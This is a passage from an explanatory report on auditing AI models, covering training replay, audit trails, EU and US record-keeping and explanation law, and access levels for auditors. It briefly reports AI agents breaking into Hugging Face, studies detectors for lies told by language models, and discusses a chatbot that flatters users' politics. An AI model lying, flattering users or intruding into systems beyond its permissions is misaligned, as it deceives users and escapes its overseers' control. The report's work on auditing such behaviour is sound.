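| 10 | 40.9% |

These chances are low. To have a 90% chance of drawing at least one faulty step, the auditor would need to draw 74 of the 200 steps if five were faulty, and 180 if only one was. The real chances are somewhat better, because the auditor also replays the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. With a checkpoint every five steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random draws would cover at least one of five skipped updates 55% of the time.

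For longer runs, the number of random draws needed depends mainly on the share of faulty steps. If 1% of steps are faulty, about 230 draws give a 90% chance of finding one, whether the run has 100,000 steps or a million. Random checks therefore work well for finding widespread faults but are likely to miss a single bad batch.

ReplayAudit tries to reduce the number of draws by looking first at unusual steps. It ranks the steps by how much the reported loss changed and how large the update was, and concentrates its draws on the top 15%. Xia and colleagues compared this with purely random draws on a 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion weights. For each method, they used the smallest number of draws that would give at least a 90% chance of hitting a fault:

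| Fault | Faulty steps in the top 15% | Random draws needed | Guided draws needed | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The guided method did well when the faulty steps looked unusual. The skipped updates didn't look unusual, so its draws from the top 15% were wasted and the audit took longer than a random one. Xia and colleagues also calculated how many draws each method needed by using their knowledge of the planted faults, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Random draws may be the safer choice for a regulator, because their chance of success doesn't depend on the kind of fault.

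### Checking a model trained from scratch

Donaghy and colleagues went further and made it possible to replay an entire training run exactly. They trained OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens of text using 48 graphics chips. To get identical results on different hardware, they fixed the order in which every chip and every machine adds its numbers. They released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with its fingerprint. When a fault interrupted training, the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint and used the fingerprints to confirm that the repeated steps matched.

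The main drawback is that training took about five times as long as it would have with standard software. Partly for this reason, the team trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower on most of the tests they report. Replaying the whole run on one chip of the same kind would take more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. These checks can guarantee that the model was trained exactly as declared only once auditors have replayed every step, though the team already describes them as a guarantee.

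*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a method with less overhead. At every step, the software calculates a small summary of the weights, along with fingerprints of the optimizer state and the data, and adds them to a signed chain. It also occasionally replays a step. Training a two-billion-weight model this way was at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. A verifier can use the chain to check whether a particular piece of data was in the training set. A refused applicant might use this to learn whether the lender had trained on their previous application. To limit the overhead, the practical version relies on a protected program that runs beside the training code, and auditors would have to trust that nobody had altered that program.

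A credit scorer with a few dozen inputs needs much less record-keeping. An auditor could probably rerun its entire training in minutes and compare the final weights. But the lender would still have to file a fingerprint of the data before any dispute arose. Otherwise, the auditor couldn't rule out that the lender had later changed both the data and the model.

Replay also exposes the data and checkpoints to the auditor, and these may include trade secrets or people's medical and financial details. Shavit suggests running the replay on isolated computers that both sides trust. The developer would at first disclose only fingerprints of the files, and later load the files themselves onto those computers. The auditor would learn whether the checks succeeded without seeing the files.

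### Bills of materials and audit trails

Replay checks the calculations, but a regulator may also want to know who chose the data, which tests the model passed and who allowed the lender to use it. Two systems from January 2026 record this kind of information.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that automatically produces a bill of materials, or list of components, for a trained model. The developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings, and the platform does the training. It then lists the inputs, settings, software environment and outputs, adds a fingerprint of each file and signs the list. Anyone can verify the signature and check whether a given dataset or model matches its fingerprint. Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds for training runs that lasted between 13 seconds and four minutes.

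Such a list is better evidence than a model card, the description developers write by hand and publish with a model, because an independent party observed the training. The auditor has to trust whoever runs the platform, but doesn't have to replay the training. Vandendriessche and colleagues stress that the platform is a proof of concept. To keep the observations reliable, it doesn't let developers run their own code and handles only standard classification and prediction tasks on tables and images, which might be enough for a credit scorer but not for a language model.

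*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a running log that covers human decisions as well as technical events. For example, a manager might approve a model for a pilot with certain customers, waive a test until a certain date, or attest that the company has a licence for the data. The log records who made the decision, why, and under what conditions. Software adds entries automatically when someone starts a round of fine-tuning or changes the model's standing instructions.

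Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose AI assistant recommends a mortgage to a customer. The bank's underwriters later tell the customer that the mortgage is unsuitable for their income. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the assistant was running that day, what instructions it had and who had approved it. At many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files and emails. With an audit trail, the bank could look it up, but it would still have to work out why the assistant gave that advice. Ojewale and colleagues say such trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation".

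As in ReplayAudit, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so an auditor can detect later changes. This doesn't help if an entry was false from the start. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) similarly argues that an intact chain of reinforcement learning logs shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it. A signed approval likewise shows who signed, but not whether they read the test results first.

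### How much storage a record takes

The following sizes are rough calculations from round numbers, not measurements:

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data for a credit scorer | 30,000 loans × 20 numbers × 4 bytes | 2.4 MB |
| One checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights | 7 billion × 12 bytes | 84 GB |
| 100 such checkpoints | 100 × 84 GB | 8.4 TB |
| Training text for a large language model | 15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 60 TB |
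| One checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion × 12 bytes | 12 TB |

The 12 bytes consist of four for the weight and four for each of AdamW's two running averages. Each token takes four bytes because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, and vocabularies are often larger (OPEN-1B's has 128,256 tokens). The order of the data needs almost no space if a seed can regenerate it.

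On these assumptions, the text and 100 checkpoints for a model with seven billion weights come to about 68 TB, which would fit on a few large hard drives. The credit scorer's data is small enough to email. Fine-tuning with LoRA also takes little space, and one of Xia and colleagues' checkpoints for a seven-billion-weight model was only 61 MB. The largest models need far more space, since 100 checkpoints with a trillion weights each would take 1,200 TB. These estimates leave out the unfiltered raw data, which may be much larger than the final training set.

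Developers can save space by deleting most of the checkpoints. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying the training behind scientific results, the verifier picks random segments of the run after each pass through the data. The researcher keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. The remaining checkpoints are enough to check the run, but an auditor who later wanted to trace a refusal back to particular loans might have to rebuild the deleted ones by rerunning much of the training.

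### Fair, lawful and suitable data

If an auditor replays every step of a credit model's training and finds no discrepancies, the auditor knows which data and methods produced the weights. But lender A, which used repayments as labels, and lender B, which used a loan officer's ratings, would both pass this check. If the officer had marked down applicants from one neighbourhood, replay would reproduce the effect of those ratings exactly.

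An auditor can have a complete dataset without knowing what is wrong with it, especially when it contains 400 billion tokens. The pneumonia dataset, for instance, left out the treatment that explained the asthma rule. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove biases, but their claim that it lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present seems too strong. Vandendriessche and colleagues more cautiously warn that biased or deliberately corrupted data in a valid format "will evade detection", because their platform doesn't assess the quality of a dataset or the intent behind it.

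A fingerprint identifies the exact dataset, but it doesn't show that the lender was entitled to use it. Someone still has to find out whether the applicants agreed to this use, or whether the law allows it without their agreement. A manager's recorded statement that the data are lawful shows who is answerable if they are not.

Whether the training data suit the model's purpose depends on the people the model will be used on. A lender could train a model on loans from a decade of low interest rates, keep flawless records, and then use it after rates had risen sharply. The recorded evaluation results might reveal the problem if the lender had tested the model on recent applicants. If it hadn't, the auditor would need to test the model on them.

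## What the law now requires providers to keep and show

An auditor can check a training record only if someone kept it and has to hand it over. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document much about their training data, but a close reading suggests that most won't have to keep the data itself. US lending rules focus more on what a lender tells the applicants it refuses than on how it built its model.

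### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The second covers AI that is, or is part of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. A network that reads chest X-rays would usually belong to the second group.

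Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or places it on the market. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that trains and uses its own credit scorer is both a provider and a deployer.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake it for a general pause.

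Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppose a lender introduces a credit scorer in November 2027 and retrains it every year on new loans, with the same architecture and inputs. Each retraining changes the weights and may change who gets a loan. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether this counts as a significant change of design. If retraining doesn't count, the lender could replace the network's rule every year without having to document the data behind it under the Act.

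### What a provider must find out about its data

Under Article 10, a provider has to manage its data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This covers the training data, the testing data and the validation data, which developers use to compare settings during development. Several of the required checks match problems in the cases described earlier:

| What the provider must examine | A case where it would have mattered |
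|---|---|
| Where the data came from, and why someone first collected any personal data | Developers took X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different collections |
| How people labelled and cleaned the data | The pneumonia dataset apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero |
| What the data are supposed to measure | Lender A's labels were repayments and lender B's were a loan officer's ratings |
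| Biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination | The loan officer might have marked down one neighbourhood |
| Gaps that prevent compliance | The pneumonia data left out patients' treatment |
| The setting in which people will use the system | A network trained on X-rays from New York and the NIH did worse in Indiana |

This rule mainly concerns origin, and its requirements are the right ones. The duty to look for bias also concerns legitimacy. But the standard is flexible, because the data need only be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and most providers of credit and hiring systems will judge for themselves whether they have met it.

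One part of the amended Act makes later audits harder. A provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive, to test whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. A new Article 4a in the Omnibus allows this when no other data would do, but the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The provider must also record why it needed the data. An auditor who wanted to repeat the test a few years later would have that explanation but would probably have to collect the data again.

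### Documents about the data, or the data itself

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. The table below compares them with the items in a complete training record:

| Item in the training record | What the technical documentation must contain |
|---|---|
| Training data | A general description, with the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider chose them |
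| Labels | The labelling procedure |
| Preparation of the data | The cleaning methods |
| Order of the examples and random seeds | Nothing specific |
| Settings | The training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them |
| Software and hardware | Relevant software versions, the hardware the system should run on, and the computing resources used in training |
| Checkpoints and weights | Nothing specific |
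| Test results | The test logs and all test reports, dated and signed |
| Human decisions | Trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements, and later changes to the system |

The provider has to file the test records themselves, but only a description of the data. An auditor could learn from the description that lender B's labels were a loan officer's ratings. Without the data itself, though, the auditor couldn't retrain the network with some of the loans left out, recompute a SHAP value that uses the training data as its baseline, or replay a single training step.

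Annex IV also requires providers to describe the system's "general logic", what it is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. These items cover how the system works, but only in outline. "Parameters" could mean the weights or the inputs, and a provider could probably satisfy the requirement with a one-page description of the inputs that matter most. A provider that filed a circuit instead would face the instability that Mahale measured.

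Smaller companies may give all this information on a simpler form, which the Commission still has to design. The Omnibus extends this option to companies somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones. How far the form simplifies the part about data matters a lot, because a small company can supply a credit-scoring system that is used to decide a great many loans.

How long must a provider keep these things? Article 18 sets a period of ten years from the date the system goes on the market, and lists what it covers:

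- the technical documentation
- the documentation of the provider's quality management system
- documents on any changes that an outside assessor approved
- the outside assessor's decisions
- the declaration that the system complies with EU law

The list doesn't include datasets, weights or checkpoints. The second item comes closest, because Article 17 of the Act requires the quality management system to include procedures for storing and retaining data. A provider therefore needs a policy on how long it keeps its training data, but the Act doesn't set the length. A provider could apparently delete the data soon after launch and still comply with the wording of Article 18, as long as it kept the written policy for ten years.

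A national authority that enforces the Act could still reasonably argue that providers must keep the datasets used to develop a high-risk system for as long as it might ask for them. Article 74 entitles these authorities to "full access" to those datasets, as far as they need it for their work. This right would have little effect if a provider could delete the data first.

The narrower reading still looks stronger. The legislators listed in detail what providers must keep for ten years and left the data out. The Omnibus separately allows the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, to order a company to retain "all data and documents" the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office would have little need for such an order if every provider already had to keep everything.

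The AI Office's power is also limited mostly to systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, where the same company or group developed both the system and the model. It also covers systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office could order a company that sells a hiring assistant based on its own language model to keep the training data. It generally couldn't give that order to a bank about its credit scorer, or to the maker of an X-ray network that counts as a medical device, because the rules leave both to other authorities. An order to keep data also can't restore deleted data.

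By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. A lender could argue that it needs old loan records in case an authority wants to inspect them. That argument would be much easier to make if the AI Act set a fixed period for keeping such records.

### The proposal to keep datasets in 2020

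In February 2020, more than a year before it proposed the Act, the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The White Paper proposed that developers of high-risk systems keep accurate records about the data used for training and testing, documentation of their methods and, in certain justified cases, the datasets themselves. Developers would keep all this for a limited and reasonable time so that authorities could test or inspect it on request.

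The White Paper distinguished records about data from the data itself, which further supports reading Article 18 narrowly. The Act made keeping the records a general duty with a fixed period. Apart from the AI Office's new power, it did not say which cases would justify keeping the datasets.

The Scottish Government said in its response to the Commission's consultation that keeping training data might not always help. The pneumonia dataset is an example, because it left out patients' treatment.

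But this only shows that the data are sometimes not enough. Zech and colleagues could test their explanation of the hospital shortcut because they had the X-rays and could retrain the network on a different mix of them. With only a description of the dataset, they could have suspected that the network was recognising the hospital, but they couldn't have tested it. The cost of storage is no reason to delete a credit scorer's data if they take up only a few megabytes, although privacy may be.

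### Data first and weights last

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, an authority can also ask for the documentation and the datasets whenever they are relevant to its task. It can see the source code only if the code is necessary for judging whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the provider's data and documents have failed to settle this.

The article doesn't mention weights. An older EU regulation on product safety gives market surveillance authorities general powers to demand technical information and access to software built into a product. They could probably use these powers to obtain a credit scorer's weights, but the AI Act would be clearer if it mentioned weights.

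Annex VII covers assessments by notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale. A notified body gets full access to the datasets where relevant. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

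Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are currently the only stand-alone systems that involve notified bodies. Providers assess their own credit and hiring systems, so a notified body would be more likely to examine the X-ray network than the credit scorer.

This order puts evidence about origin first and evidence about mechanism last, which suits those who hold that weights leave a model unexplained. The reason for it is probably more practical, since a company's code and weights are often its most valuable secrets, and Annex VII makes access to the model subject to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property. However, an auditor who has the data and documents but not the weights can't check that the documents describe the model in use, or look for a second mechanism that responds to a proxy for race.

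For banks, the authority in charge will normally be their existing financial supervisor. An equality body can also obtain documentation by asking the authority in charge, under a provision that the Omnibus rewrote. This access matters for legitimacy because a body that deals with discrimination may be best placed to decide whether a lender's rule is acceptable.

### Logs of the system at work

Training records show how a provider made a system. An auditor investigating one refusal also needs the system's input and output that day and the version that was running. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor how the system performs in use.

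The Act doesn't specify what the logs must contain, except for certain biometric systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for developers, advises them to decide this based on the system's purpose and risks. It suggests giving each dataset and each training run a unique identifier. This is good advice, because someone investigating a decision could then trace the model that made it back to its training data. But the identifier doesn't help if the provider has deleted the dataset.

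Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep them with their other regulatory records. Deployers have a similar duty. Providers must keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years. If a lender refuses an applicant in January and the applicant complains in September, the lender may still have a full description of the training data but no record of the inputs that led to the refusal.

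With good logs, an auditor could resubmit the same application and then change one input at a time, so the logs are mainly useful for answering the question about the input. If the auditor can also run the right version of the weights, they can use the logs to find which application to trace through the network.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to write technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing; give information to companies that build on it; have a policy for complying with copyright law; and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of certain free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. All four duties concern origin to some degree, but the public summary describes the training content only in broad terms.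 It might show that a model was trained on a certain website, but not which pages.

The Commission gained the power to evaluate these models on 2 August 2026, the date given for Article 92. It can do so when a provider's documents don't settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect eight days later, sets out what the Commission may demand:

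- queries through the provider's programming interface
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it

The Commission may ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. This is white-box access, as Casper and colleagues use the term, and it allows the kind of experiment that mechanistic explanations depend on. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

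The list includes the weights but not the training data, although it isn't exhaustive and the Commission can request documents and information separately. For a credit scorer, the Act instead names the datasets and omits the weights. The difference makes some sense because the Commission will often want to know what a general-purpose model can do, and an evaluator finds that out by running it. The authority that supervises a lender, however, has to judge whether the lender used suitable data.

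A lender that builds its credit scorer on another company's language model depends on that company for much of its own documentation. The Omnibus requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the lender needs to comply with the Act. A small lender may still have to accept whatever terms a large AI company offers.

### What a refused applicant can demand in Europe

The materials described so far all go to authorities, but Article 86 also entitles individuals to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain clearly and meaningfully what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the systems in Annex III, including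 those for credit and hiring.

"Main elements" could mean a short list of inputs, such as income and missed payments, or it could include the lender's cut-off and what a loan officer did with the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation has to enable people to challenge the decision. On this view, a correct list of inputs wouldn't be enough if it gave the applicant no way to spot a mistake. On either reading, the article helps answer the question about the input, and probably a little of the question about mechanism, but it doesn't entitle anyone to learn about the training data.

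The deployer gives the explanation, though it may have bought the system and never seen its weights. The provider has to document the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs, so a bank's explanation may be only as good as the tool its supplier provides. If that tool is SHAP, the explanations the bank gives its customers will have SHAP's problems.

The right may also have little effect at the moment. The Omnibus postponed the main duties in the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a credit or hiring system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems covers deployers as well as providers, so it could limit the right even after that. On a literal reading, someone refused by an old, unchanged system might have no right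 to an explanation under the AI Act.

Such a person may still have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, which takes priority where it provides the same right. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an organisation makes such decisions, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

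The EU Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested the customer couldn't afford it. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result.

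The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A neural network's weights and a list of its operations therefore wouldn't satisfy the GDPR, however complete they were. In effect, the law now requires explanations given to individuals to meet Lillicrap and Kording's demand that an explanation be short enough to grasp.

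The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

The word "actually" also means that the explanation must describe the procedure used for this customer. A plausible account of what usually matters in lending wouldn't be enough. The ruling therefore requires faithful explanations but doesn't specify a test for faithfulness. A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

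The GDPR right does not always apply when a person makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the rule may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader here, because it covers decisions based on a system's output even when a person is involved.

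### Credit refusals and bank models in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender may not simply answer that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must relate to the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

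This rule also requires faithfulness, but it requires less explanation than the European ruling does. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. The lender names what mattered but need not say what would have changed the result, so the notice answers only part of the question about the input.

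For traditional scoring systems, which give each factor a number of points, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the minimum, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors where the applicant falls furthest behind. These invented figures show that the choice can matter:

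| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the minimum | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Payment history | 10 | 18 | 22 |

Under the first method, the applicant is 5 points behind on income and 8 behind on payment history, so payment history is the main reason. Under the second, the gaps are 20 and 12, so income is the main reason. The problem of choosing a baseline is therefore much older than SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues' argument for a reference applicant close to the approval threshold favours the first method, but the commentary accepts both, as well as other methods that give substantially similar results. It is hard to say whether Shapley values for a neural network meet that test, because the two approved methods assume that each factor has its own points.

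Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. That is over four times the AI Act's minimum for logs. But the requirement concerns individual applications and doesn't mention training data.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. The November 2025 proposal for the new rule left the duty to give reasons unchanged. It mainly targeted the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for using a neutral-looking factor that disproportionately excluded a protected group, unless the lender had a sufficient business justification. The effects test concerns the legitimacy of a factor, so without it an applicant could still learn that a factor led to the refusal, but would find it harder to use this law to argue that the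 lender shouldn't have used it.

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to rely on them. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) established this approach in 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. It also asked them to assess the quality and relevance of the data, and to have people who hadn't built the model challenge it.

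That guidance covered both mechanism and origin, but it served supervisors and the bank's own reviewers, not applicants. Because it was guidance and not law, a bank couldn't violate it as it could violate Regulation B. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they could adapt their model checks to their size and the complexity of their models, and that it didn't require them to validate every model each year.

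The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, considered the question across all industries in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024. The report describes accountability as a chain that leads from information about a system, through independent evaluation, to consequences for those responsible. On this view, keeping documentation matters because evaluators may need it long after the developer has finished work. The documentation would mainly help answer questions about origin. However, the report only makes recommendations and does not require lenders to keep anything.

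## What a regulator should require

Under existing law, a European lender apparently has to keep a description of its training data for ten years but may delete the data itself soon after launch. A regulator could also insist on submitting test applications, inspecting the weights, seeing the data and code, or getting a training record complete enough to replay. It could forbid opaque models for some decisions.

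The regulator has to settle the terms of an audit before anything goes wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only inputs and outputs, and depends on the company for anything more. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation carried out after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

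### Queries as the minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should always be able to query the trained model that made the decisions under audit, because every other kind of evidence fits many models. The same training data can produce networks that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the architecture and settings. The same training procedure gives different networks when the data differ, and the same architecture can produce almost any decision, depending on its weights.

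Queries also keep most trade secrets private, and they let an auditor apply the same test to lenders with very different models and examine situations that haven't yet arisen. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

Cen and Alur accept that queries don't reveal everything, such as what the developers intended or why they made their choices. To decide how much further access an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a statistical test, whose result can depend on who has to prove what. New York City's law on hiring software, for instance, requires statistically significant bias audits without specifying whether the auditor should presume that the software complies.

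Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. A lender approves 50% of 400 applicants from one group and 42% of 400 from the other, a gap of 8 points. The standard error of that gap is:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 400 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who presumes compliance needs an observed gap of about 10.8 points (5 + 1.645 × 3.5) to find a breach, so the lender passes. If the law presumes non-compliance, the lender has to show that the true gap is below 5 points, and the lender fails. With so few applicants, it would fail even if the two observed approval rates were equal. With 10,000 applicants per group, it would pass with any observed gap below about 3.8 points.

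Cen and Alur conclude that a presumption of compliance encourages companies to disclose as little as possible, while a presumption of non-compliance gives them a reason to supply evidence. Presuming non-compliance seems better for high-stakes decisions, because the lender holds nearly all the evidence.

More queries help an auditor measure gaps like this one more than deeper access does. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained auditing networks to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. Going from 4 queries to 100 typically cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditing network was large enough. Access to the classifiers' internal values cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, since the gap depends only on the outputs.

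### What the weights add

In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured how often an auditing network rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. When the auditor saw only the model's final predictions, the score stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. When it saw the numerical output and all three hidden layers, the score averaged about 0.69.

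This weakens Cen and Alur's claim that query results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice, although they list manipulation as a problem for future work. The classifiers had only five inputs and used synthetic data, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to a real lender. A developer could also fake the internal values, but faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

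Casper and colleagues give broader reasons for white-box access. Queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can study its parts separately. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether harmful abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

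Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If the values computed inside the chatbot didn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't adjust its answers to users' politics. But the auditor would have to be sure of having looked in the right places, and backup mechanisms make that difficult.

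More access can also give an auditor false confidence. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies told by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind of lie, access to more of the model's internals made the detectors worse.

### What the data, code and methods add

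Casper and colleagues argue that outside-the-box access helps auditors design better tests, notice likely problems and trace faults to their sources. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group labelled the data, for example, knows which biases to test for. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues also expect developers to take fewer risks if they know someone will read the record of their choices.

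Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to training data, but US bank examiners have shown how useful development details can be. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders whose models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners built alternative models using the lenders' own algorithms and settings. For most of the lenders' models, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

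No set of queries to the original model could have shown this, because the finding concerns models that the lenders could have built but didn't. The finding also matters for legitimacy, because a disparity is harder to defend if the lender could have avoided it without giving up much. At car lenders, the examiners found models with more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had little documentation of the business need for the inputs most closely linked to race or other protected characteristics.

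### Would a ban on opaque models be enough?

A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by allowing only models that people can read. The student lender Earnest agreed in a 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, to pay $2.5 million and adopt methods that ensure it uses interpretable models for credit decisions.

Earnest's history also shows the limits of such a rule. Its model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand, which is among the easiest kinds of model to read. The Attorney General alleged that one variable, the average default rate at the applicant's college, made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. She also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model partly to copy arbitrary earlier decisions. Earnest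 denies the allegations.

Banning opaque models helps people see how a model makes its decisions, but does much less to help them find out where it learned to decide that way. Anyone who read the scorecard could have seen the weight on the college's default rate, but reading the later model wouldn't have shown whose decisions it had learned to copy.

A ban on opaque models would also rule out most networks that read X-rays. A better rule would presume against opaque models for decisions like credit scoring, but allow a lender to use one if it had evidence that a readable model would do worse. This applies Cen and Alur's point about the burden of proof to a question they don't discuss.

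### One refused loan at four levels of access

An invented case shows what each kind of evidence adds. A lender refuses an applicant who earns $20,000 and missed one payment last year. The applicant complains that their postcode lowered their score.

The regulator's auditor first resubmits the application through the lender's live system and gets a score of 0.21, the same as in the lender's log. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Changing only the postcode raises the score to 0.71, which turns the rejection into an approval. The auditor then submits other people's past applications with each of the two postcodes. If the decision changes for 14% of 1,000 applications, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 50 applications, it would be about 10 percentage points.

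The auditor doesn't yet know how the postcode enters the score or whether it predicts repayment. The lender's system might also recognise the auditor's queries and treat them differently. The auditor could reduce that risk by submitting some applications through the public website without warning the lender.

With the weights, the auditor finds a network built like the toy credit scorer, but with four inputs and three neurons:

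- Neuron 1: income in tens of thousands − 0.5 × missed payments
- Neuron 2: input 3 − 4
- Neuron 3: input 4 − 5

The sum at the output is 0.6 × neuron 1 − 0.3 × neuron 2 − 0.2 × neuron 3. For this applicant, input 3 is 8 and input 4 is 10. With the other postcode, they fall to 3 and 2, so neurons 2 and 3 pass on zero. The auditor switches off neurons 2 and 3, separately and together:

| Switched off | Sum at the output | Score | Decision |
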